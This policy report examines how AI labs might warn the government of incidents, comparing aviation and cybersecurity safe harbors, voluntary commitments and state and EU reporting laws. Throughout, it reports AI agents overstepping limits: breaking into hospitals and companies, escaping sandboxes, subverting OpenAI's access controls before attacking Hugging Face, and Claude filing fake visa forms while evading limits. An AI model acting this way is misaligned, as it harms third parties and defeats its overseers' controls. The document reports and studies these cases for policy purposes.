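Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and identifying details before it shares a report. An FAA rule forbids the agency from using the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, a pilot who reported it can still avoid a fine or suspension by meeting these conditions:

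- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.
- The violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident.
- It did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

The FAA can still record the violation. The pilot only escapes the penalty.

NASA has received more than two million reports, which it uses to alert the FAA and airlines to hazards such as confusing procedures. It is hard to say how many crashes this has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is either. But that number is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes when the recipient can't punish them and the terms are clear.

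The early-warning plan currently resembles the FAA's 1975 program more than NASA's, because Michael is building the reporting system and has also threatened uncooperative labs with export controls. Labs might speak more freely to an office that has no role in enforcement. CAISSI is the closest equivalent to NASA because it can't fine anyone, though its ties to the White House would weaken that advantage.

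Other features would be harder to copy. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but anyone in the industry could probably guess which of a handful of labs had sent a detailed report. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, so they have a strong reason to be careful even if they escape a fine. When a lab's agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the patients bear most of the risk, so a lab that escapes the penalty may have less reason to prevent the next incident.

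The FAA's separate program for airlines is a closer match in that respect, because it deals with companies. An airline can avoid a fine if it discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and makes a lasting fix that satisfies the agency. The requirement to disclose first is especially useful for early warning because it gives a company a reason to hurry, which a general promise of leniency does not.

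### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The other precedent, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies rather than individuals. It allows them to share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and with the government. An indicator is information that helps identify an attack, such as a malicious internet address or a method of getting around a security control. Companies must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. In return, the act protects them from lawsuits over sharing the information and over monitoring their own networks. It also gives them some protection from antitrust law, which matters when competitors exchange information.

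The act doesn't excuse the failure that let an attacker in. If a lab shares the address that a thief used to steal customer data, a customer can't sue the lab for sharing the address but can still sue it for poor security. Some jailbreaks might fit the act's definition as methods of getting around a security control, but a false visa application or a model that turned out to be unexpectedly good at designing pathogens would be much harder to fit.

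Constantin reports that the industry considers the act a pillar of collective defense, but the government's automated sharing program has done badly. In 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of indicators shared through the program had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. The loss of one large contributor was a major reason. Legal protection can remove an obstacle to sharing, but companies and agencies also need to find the exchange useful and trust its security.

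| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mostly individuals | Companies and other organizations |
| What they report | Mistakes and hazards | Signs of attacks and ways to stop them |
| Protection | No FAA fine or suspension | No lawsuits over the sharing or monitoring |
| Main limits | Excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations | Does not excuse poor security |
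| Results | More than two million reports | Industry support, but a steep fall in automated sharing |

A lab would want protections from both systems because they cover different risks. Under the aviation rules, the regulator forgives the mistake itself, but that doesn't bind anyone else. The 2015 act can block private lawsuits because it is a statute, but it doesn't excuse the underlying mistake.

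The act was apparently still in force when the White House sent out its memo on December 8, with three days left before it expired, though accounts of its status conflict. Stan's article on the memo says that Congress let the protections lapse in January after a brief reinstatement. EconoTimes gives December 11, 2026, as the end date and cites the law that set it, Public Law 119-103, approved on September 2. 정 also writes that an extension runs until December 11. The December date is better supported, and the January lapse was probably an earlier one.

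The News International describes the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress doesn't renew the act. The memo could replace only part of the act's protection. Agencies could agree not to penalize companies for what they share, but a memo can't stop a customer from suing or give competitors immunity from private antitrust claims.

### Would a safe harbor excuse negligence?

A safe harbor is a promise that a company that reports a problem will face limited or no penalty for it. Critics object that this would protect careless companies from penalties. A lab could skimp on its sandboxes, wait for an agent to escape, and then avoid a fine by reporting the escape, while competitors that had spent more on prevention would get no reward for it.

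The usual reply is that the safe harbor can exclude deliberate or repeated faults, as the aviation system does. This deals with the worst cases but would still protect many careless decisions. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious hacking test continue. This was apparently bad judgment rather than a deliberate choice to let agents attack someone, so a rule that excluded only deliberate faults would protect it. Excluding all negligence would go too far, because almost any incident looks negligent afterwards and labs could no longer rely on the safe harbor.

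Excluding repeated faults from protection also needs care, because if every report counted against a lab, the most candid lab would lose its protection first. The FAA avoids this by counting violations it has established, not the reports a pilot has sent to NASA. For AI, officials could withdraw protection when a lab reports a weakness, fails to repair it and has another incident with the same cause. A lab would also lose protection if it knew about the first incident and did not report it. Under those rules, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to report its agents' forbidden internet access before the attack on Hugging Face.

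It is harder to decide who should pay for the damage. If the safe harbor blocked private lawsuits, a small company might have to pay to repair servers that a lab's agent had broken into. Letting victims sue weakens the incentive to report, as the earlier calculation showed, but it seems fairer, and the risk of having to pay damages gives labs a reason to prevent incidents. Congress could reduce this conflict by barring the report as evidence in court while letting victims use other evidence, including the lab's original logs. Sending the report would then do little to harm either the lab's defense or the victim's case.

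## How does the plan relate to the labs' voluntary commitments?

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence did not promise to tell the government about incidents. In October, the task force's leaders demanded that AI companies do so. Michael's early-warning system would add the incident reporting that the accord lacks, although some older pledges come closer to it.

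### The text of the accord

The accord fits on one page, with the signatures on another, and also goes by the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes it almost clause by clause. Its opening principle is that each company must answer for the safety of what it builds and earn the trust of its customers and the public. Companies that train and deploy frontier models need processes for resolving issues promptly, and each company must set up four layers of controls and audits:

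1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
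4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The accord acknowledges that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the companies committed to the steps either way.

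None of these clauses involves notifying the government. The teams and auditors report only to the board committee. The stated aim is to give each company, its customers and the public confidence in the technology. A lab could follow every clause and repair a faulty sandbox within a day without ever telling officials that an agent had escaped from it.

The omission is surprising because the first layer deals directly with the summer's break-ins. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the layer's wording to disclosures by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic had by then reported a fourth case of Claude entering someone else's systems. It apparently discovered its model's visa applications at about the time its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord. The company told the government about them itself, though the accord didn't require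 it to.

The accord could still speed up early warnings, because better monitoring would help labs notice incidents sooner. An auditor who reads old test records may also find incidents that the lab missed or kept quiet about. Michael's rules could build on this by having auditors check whether a lab had reported everything it should have.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contains no penalties, but a public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, which Ferguson chairs, has long pursued companies that mislead consumers by breaking published privacy promises, and it could try the same approach with a lab that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor. This wouldn't help with late warnings, because the accord doesn't commit labs to tell the government anything.

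### Who signed and who didn't

Six executives signed for their companies: Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Nvidia is best known for making the chips that most labs use. The government's December statement lists SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, even though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it. Both companies develop their own models and rent out the data centers where other companies run theirs. Amazon has reportedly already acted as an early-warning source by tipping off the government about the jailbreak that led to June's export controls on Anthropic.

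The table compares other voluntary efforts that the two companies have joined. Its last column covers the companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, when it announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

| Company | 2026 accord | 2023 White House commitments | 2024 Seoul commitments | 2025 Forum agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
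| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reporting system limited to the accord's signers would leave out two of the country's largest technology companies. The October demand for reports was addressed to all AI companies, so the task force evidently wants wider coverage.

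Zuckerberg wrote the first draft of the accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. According to Stan, Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson there, then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a text. Huang and administration officials helped shape it. A company has little reason to pledge to report itself, but the officials could have asked for a reporting duty. They may not have wanted one yet, or may have preferred a short text that everyone would sign within days.

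The signers disagree about how much the accord settles. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", but David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If Sacks's view prevails, the administration has little reason to add a reporting duty. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team is of limited use if executives can ignore it, which is a good argument for the accord's board committee and also an argument for letting the team contact the government without an executive's approval.

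### The deadlines of December 3

The accord had no timetable until December 3, when the task force and the six companies met and agreed on dates. Clayton, Michael, Kupor and Ferguson attended, according to Stan. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

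The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is weaker than the other promises because a company could keep it without holding the meeting.

None of the five commitments concerns incident reporting, even though the official building the reporting system attended the meeting. The participants repeated the government's reassurance about a real warning, the recent cryptography discoveries, so they evidently discuss such events without having agreed on a rule for reporting them.

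The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A lab could hire its auditor on the last permitted day, a month before the board committee is due to meet, so the first reviews may be mostly about plans.

The January standards still give companies a good opportunity to prepare for early warnings. They are due 12 days before the task force's 120-day window closes. A company could use them to specify which events its engineers must escalate and who has the authority to phone the government at night. If Michael's rules arrived later, the company would only have to add the phone number and adjust the criteria.

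### What happened to the earlier pledges

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the Biden White House, and eight more joined that September. They agreed to work toward sharing information among companies and governments about "trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards". The second item resembles a capability warning, and the third describes jailbreaks. The 2023 commitments were therefore closer to Michael's assignment than the 2026 accord is, although they named no government office and set no deadline.

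The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 partly did this by requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as PPC Land reports. The revocation didn't formally cancel the companies' promises, but it removed the legal requirement behind some of them.

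Compliance had been uneven anyway. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half the available points overall and 17 percent on protecting model weights. A company may do more than it discloses, especially about security, so these scores probably understate what some companies did. But officials who rely on a voluntary promise also can't easily tell whether a company that discloses little is keeping it.

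The next major pledge came in May 2024, when 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a framework that defined intolerable risks and explained what it would do if a model came close to them. Companies were also to share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", as appropriate, which leaves the decision to each company.

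The Seoul commitments produced more visible results than those of 2023 because companies agreed to publish frameworks by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks that March. Setting a deadline for a specific document seems to have worked reasonably well, which is encouraging for the accord's December dates. Incident reports are harder to secure this way because outsiders usually can't tell when a company has failed to file one, whereas they can see when a framework is missing.

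Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Under a March 2025 agreement, members share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access, and capabilities of concern. Of the voluntary pledges, this agreement most closely matches the October list of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

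The Forum's agreement is mainly for sharing information between companies. This can be valuable because another lab can often use a technical warning faster than an agency can. But the government is not a member, and neither is a hospital whose server an AI agent has entered. Michael could ask the Forum to copy its notices to officials, though members might share less if they feared every message would reach a regulator.

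Companies are still making new pledges. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles in December 2026. These ten principles for "a human-centred approach" to AI followed a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. Microsoft is absent from the accord, but its signature on the principles suggests that it doesn't object to voluntary pledges in general.

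### The labs' own safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy for managing severe risks. The policies focus on what a model can do, so they are better suited to capability warnings than to incidents.

Anthropic made the clearest promise to inform the government. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it would "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than its second safety level, which was then the baseline. This promise depended on how dangerous a model was, and the policy set no specific deadline for the notice. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave regular public risk reports a larger role. These reports suit gradual changes, but they come out months apart.

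Google DeepMind's promise, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, had a higher threshold. It covered models that had reached a critical capability level, a point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. If such a model posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company promised only to "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities". Google would have to conclude that its own precautions had failed before the promise applied.

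The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no comparable trigger for telling a government. OpenAI committed to publishing the results of its tests for dangerous abilities when it releases major models. Officials can read those results at the same time as everyone else.

None of these promises covers the break-ins of 2026 well. An agent that gets into a company's server by guessing a weak password may not have crossed any threshold for dangerous capability, because this takes little skill. Gemini's break-ins during the Irregular test would almost certainly not have met Google DeepMind's standard, but the three affected companies still needed to know about them.

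In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning model behavior that departs from what developers or users intended, and published six incidents at the same time. The framework is closer to incident reporting than the older policies are, because it starts from what a model did.

Publishing incidents helps researchers and other labs learn from them, and lets outsiders compare later events with them. But publication can't replace an early warning, because a company often has to close a security hole before describing it in public. That same month, OpenAI notified Australia's Medicare agency of a breach it had suspected since mid-August, so a company can be adopting new disclosure rules while it has yet to notify a victim.

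### Testing before release

The government also learns about models through voluntary testing. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes its aim of working "collaboratively with the private sector" to protect information systems. Under the order, labs can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models during a 30-day review window, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), but the government can't approve or block a release.

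The order partly restored what Trump had removed on his first day back in office. Biden's order had required companies to share their test results, but they can decline under Trump's. O'Brien (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed Trump's order but complained that the administration was redoing "something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

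Testing a model before release lets officials ask their own questions, such as how many hacking problems it can solve. They know when the test will happen and can have specialists ready. An early warning arrives without notice and concerns something the lab has already seen, such as a stolen model or an agent in a stranger's network.

Pre-release testing can also begin long after a lab starts using a model. Suppose a lab finishes training a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in July. A 30-day review would begin in June, when agents built on the model could already have been working inside the lab for five months. A research model that the lab never intends to release, like one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, might not go through the review at all.

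Problems can appear after release too. Millions of users with unlimited time may find jailbreaks that a small group of testers missed in a month. An attacker may also steal a model that passed every test. The government needs warnings for these cases, however good its testing becomes.

Warnings from labs and tests by CAISSI would work better together. If a lab warns that its agents are sharing credentials between test runs, CAISSI can look for the same behavior in the next company's model. Test results can also help officials judge an incident, because the officials will already know roughly what the model can do. CAISSI's uncertain independence is a problem for both methods.

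The June order also created a cybersecurity clearinghouse, according to PPC Land. A clearinghouse gathers information from many sources and passes it to those who need it, so it might be able to handle some of the labs' warnings. It would presumably be better suited to warnings about software flaws than to one about a fabricated homicide tip.

### The commitments compared

The table gives the date of each policy because companies revise their policies. "No penalty" means that the commitment itself includes no penalty, though laws may still apply.

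| Commitment | What companies report | To whom | How fast | If they fail to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | Companies and governments | No deadline | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Their risk frameworks, plus sensitive details | The public; home governments "as appropriate" | Frameworks by February 2025; no deadline for details | No penalty |
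| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Other members | No published deadline | No published penalty |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | A model that poses an unmitigated risk to public safety | Government authorities | No deadline | No penalty |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Test results for major models | The public | Around release | No penalty |
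| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | A model that needs more than baseline protections | A US government entity | No deadline | No penalty |
| Pre-release testing, June 2026 | Access to the most cyber-capable models | National security agencies | During a 30-day window before release | The government can't block the release |
| OpenAI's misalignment framework, September 2026 | Misaligned behavior | The public | Unclear | Unclear |
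| White House accord, September 2026 | Findings of internal teams and auditors | The company's board committee | First meeting expected by January 31, 2027 | No penalty |

No company has clearly promised in any of these to call a government within a set number of hours or days of discovering an incident. Michael could fill this gap without a new law by asking each lab to sign a one-page addition to the accord stating which events to report, by when and to whom. A lab that refused would have to explain why, after telling the public that it takes responsibility for its technology.

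### Could the industry keep its own reporting standards?

The accord's clause on regular meetings could grow into a permanent industry body. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation. Londono considers it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, expects the United States to keep to self-regulation. Vinh Nguyen's proposal for the Council on Foreign Relations goes further and would have such a body help write the rules for notifying the government. The body could then also maintain those rules by updating the list of reportable events, running a common severity scale and checking that members comply.

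The nuclear industry offers the best evidence that this can work. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. Nobody was hurt. The lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who made a similar mistake 18 months later, and much of a reactor core melted. The utilities then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and sends each utility reports of mishaps at the others. They had a strong shared interest in this because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

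AI labs have some of the same motivation. The public may not distinguish between one company's rogue agents and another's, and a disaster could bring strict regulation for everyone. But nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, so they had little to lose by helping one another. AI labs compete for the same customers and staff, and an incident report can show rivals what a lab is working on. The utilities also had a federal regulator, which could shut down a plant that ignored its peers.

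The chemical industry's experience was worse. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, American chemical companies set up Responsible Care, a program whose members promised to follow certain principles. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with similar companies outside the program and found that the members were reducing their pollution more slowly. At the time, the program had no outside checks on compliance and rarely punished anyone. The accord does require outside auditors, but each company chooses its own, and the findings go to its board.

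The main danger for incident reporting is that companies would decide what counts as a failure. They could report fewer incidents without hiding anything, by choosing a narrow definition that sounds reasonable. A standard that covered only events that caused measurable harm would exclude the message board that OpenAI's agents built before attacking Hugging Face, and one that covered only "unauthorized access" would exclude the visa applications.

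Wall Street's Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) deals with this problem in several ways. Its rules need the SEC's approval, and its board must have more public members than industry members. Brokerage firms must report certain violations within 30 days of when they concluded, or "reasonably should have concluded", that a violation occurred. A firm therefore can't avoid the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. A similar rule would be useful for labs, which could otherwise delay a report by continuing to investigate, but they would need a much shorter deadline for emergencies such as an AI agent loose in a hospital's network.

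FINRA can also expel a firm, and most brokers can't deal with the public without belonging to it. An AI company that left a voluntary body would lose little except goodwill. Microsoft and Amazon, both large developers, have stayed out of the accord with no obvious harm to themselves. Congress could require membership, but the administration isn't seeking new laws. The government could instead make membership a condition of federal contracts, which would give companies that sell to the government a reason to stay.

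Dividing the work would be sensible. The government should decide which events a lab must always report and how quickly, because those choices determine what officials and victims learn. An industry body could maintain the technical details, such as how to score an agent's behavior or which logs to keep. An auditor who reports to both could check whether a lab's count of its own incidents is plausible.

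## What incident reports does the law already require?

*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reported that in October the task force called immediate disclosure of rogue behavior "not optional." But existing law did not require labs to report most of this year's incidents. California and the European Union already have reporting laws for advanced AI, and New York and Illinois will have them from January 1, 2027. These laws mostly cover deaths, injuries and enormous damage. Federal law has no reporting requirement specific to AI, although some rules on cyberattacks apply to labs.

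### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a rough measure of a model's size and cost. The developer of such a model must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
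- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control.

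Under this definition, a foreign spy could copy a lab's most advanced model and the lab wouldn't have to tell California unless someone got hurt. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments narrowed some incident categories to events that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the lab was using the model internally. The public can't obtain it through a records request. Every developer of a covered model has to report, but the penalty applies only to those with annual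 revenue above $500 million.

Two other parts of SB 53 may be more useful for early warning than the incident reports. Large developers must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they tell a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such an employee could contact Michael's office even if the lab had decided not to report the danger.

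It is unclear how many incidents labs have reported to California. The first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

New York's law uses the same definition of an incident but a much shorter deadline. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to notify a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe so. As under FINRA's rule for brokerage firms, a lab can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more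 room for argument.

The governor of Illinois signed a law on July 6, 2026 that Wilson Sonsini (2026) described as largely modeled on the other two. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The reporting duty apparently starts on January 1, 2027, before the rules on safety frameworks and audits.

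The deception category is the only one of the four that doesn't require harm. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked whether it would cover the attack on Hugging Face. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions to obtain stolen answers, which might count as deceiving the developer, but they might also have simply used every available means to solve the task, without hiding anything. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because an attack that injured nobody and cost little is far from showing a greater risk of 50 deaths.

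Arnold and Llerena concluded in July, before OpenAI published its technical report, that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The technical report strengthens the case that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls, since they had taken over software that limited their access to outside material. It is weaker evidence of deception or catastrophic risk, so the conclusion still seems right. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the definition is circular, because officials need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, but the lab only has to send one if it already knows that the model was both.

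### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has required incident reports from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The requirement applies to models with "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to qualify. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

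A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is far broader than California's, because one seriously injured person is enough and there is no billion-dollar minimum for property damage.

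The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the act, turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. They run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Event | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
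| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it reports quickly enough.

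The five-day deadline suits this year's break-ins much better than any rule in American state law. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, so a report would have been due by July 25. It is less certain that the duty applied, because the act regulates models that companies place on the European market. The attack came from an internal test, and only one of the two models involved was on sale.

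The Commission's power to fine these developers was due to begin on August 2, 2026. A fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, far more than California's $1 million penalty. EU officials must keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the act lets officials share information with countries that sign a confidentiality agreement. Under such an agreement, the US government could learn about an American lab's incident from the EU.

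### Federal rules on cyberattacks

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would require companies in critical sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and moved the target to May 2026, but the rule is apparently still not in force.

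CISA's 2024 draft covered most large companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it would probably apply to the leading labs. They would have to report a serious attack on their own systems, such as the theft of model weights, even if nobody got hurt. If a lab's agent broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack. The lab might not have to, even though it could be the only one that knew about the attack. Labs that hold sensitive Pentagon data under a contract must already report cyber incidents affecting that data within 72 hours.

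A rule the SEC adopted in 2023 requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". The attorney general can postpone the disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety.

This rule suits early warning poorly because it produces public announcements for investors. A break-in that seriously harms its victims can matter very little to the shareholders of a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. The rule also concerns threats to the company's own systems and information, but when Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, the systems at risk belonged to someone else. The theft of a leading model's weights would be different, because investors would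 plainly care about it.

The table compares the rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from records requests | Up to $1 million per violation |
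| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 if lives are at risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from records requests | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 if lives are at risk | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Unclear | Reportedly up to $3 million per violation |
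| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious harm, infrastructure disruption or rights violations; the code adds serious cyber breaches | 2 to 15 days | European AI Office | Officials must protect sensitive information | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| CIRCIA (apparently not yet in force) | Substantial cyber incident at a company in a critical sector | 72 hours; 24 for ransom payments | CISA | Exempt from records requests | Subpoena, then court action |
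| SEC rule | Cyber incident that is material to investors | 4 business days after the company judges it material | The public | None | SEC penalties |

The source for the Illinois penalty is *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, which the local radio station Rewind 93.5 published before the governor signed the law.

### Would Anthropic have had to report the visa applications?

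None of these rules clearly required Anthropic to report the 20 visa applications that prompted the government's demand.

California's law may not cover the model. Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, identifies it as Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, inexpensive models. Anthropic hasn't published how much computing power it used to train this one, but it could well be below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

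Even if the model were large enough, the applications would almost certainly not qualify. They injured nobody, so only the deception category could apply. The forms may have misled the State Department, but the law concerns deception of the developer. There is some evidence that the model got around Anthropic's controls, since Izvestia Ukraine reported that Anthropic had told it not to create accounts or buy anything, and that it evaded limits on filling in and sending online forms. But Cross reported that the applications were incomplete and came after the practice websites failed to load, which sounds more like confusion than concealment. It would be even harder to argue that incomplete visa forms show a greater risk of mass death.

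The EU's definition is broader, but the applications don't clearly fit any of its categories either. Haiku 4.5 also may not count as a model with systemic risk, and the AI Office might not expect a report about harm that occurred only in the United States. The SEC's rule didn't apply because Anthropic was not yet a listed company when it discovered the applications. The applications also hardly threatened Anthropic's own systems.

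The next table shows when a report would have been due if each rule had applied. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September, so the dates are based on an assumed discovery between September 21 and 30.

| Rule | Did Anthropic have to report? | If so, to whom and by when |
|---|---|---|
| California | Almost certainly not | Office of Emergency Services, October 6–15 |
| New York and Illinois | No, because the laws weren't in force; almost certainly not under their definition either | State offices, September 24–October 3 |
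| European Union | Probably not | AI Office, October 6–15 |
| CIRCIA | No | CISA, September 24–October 3 |
| SEC rule | No | The public, 4 business days after judging it material |

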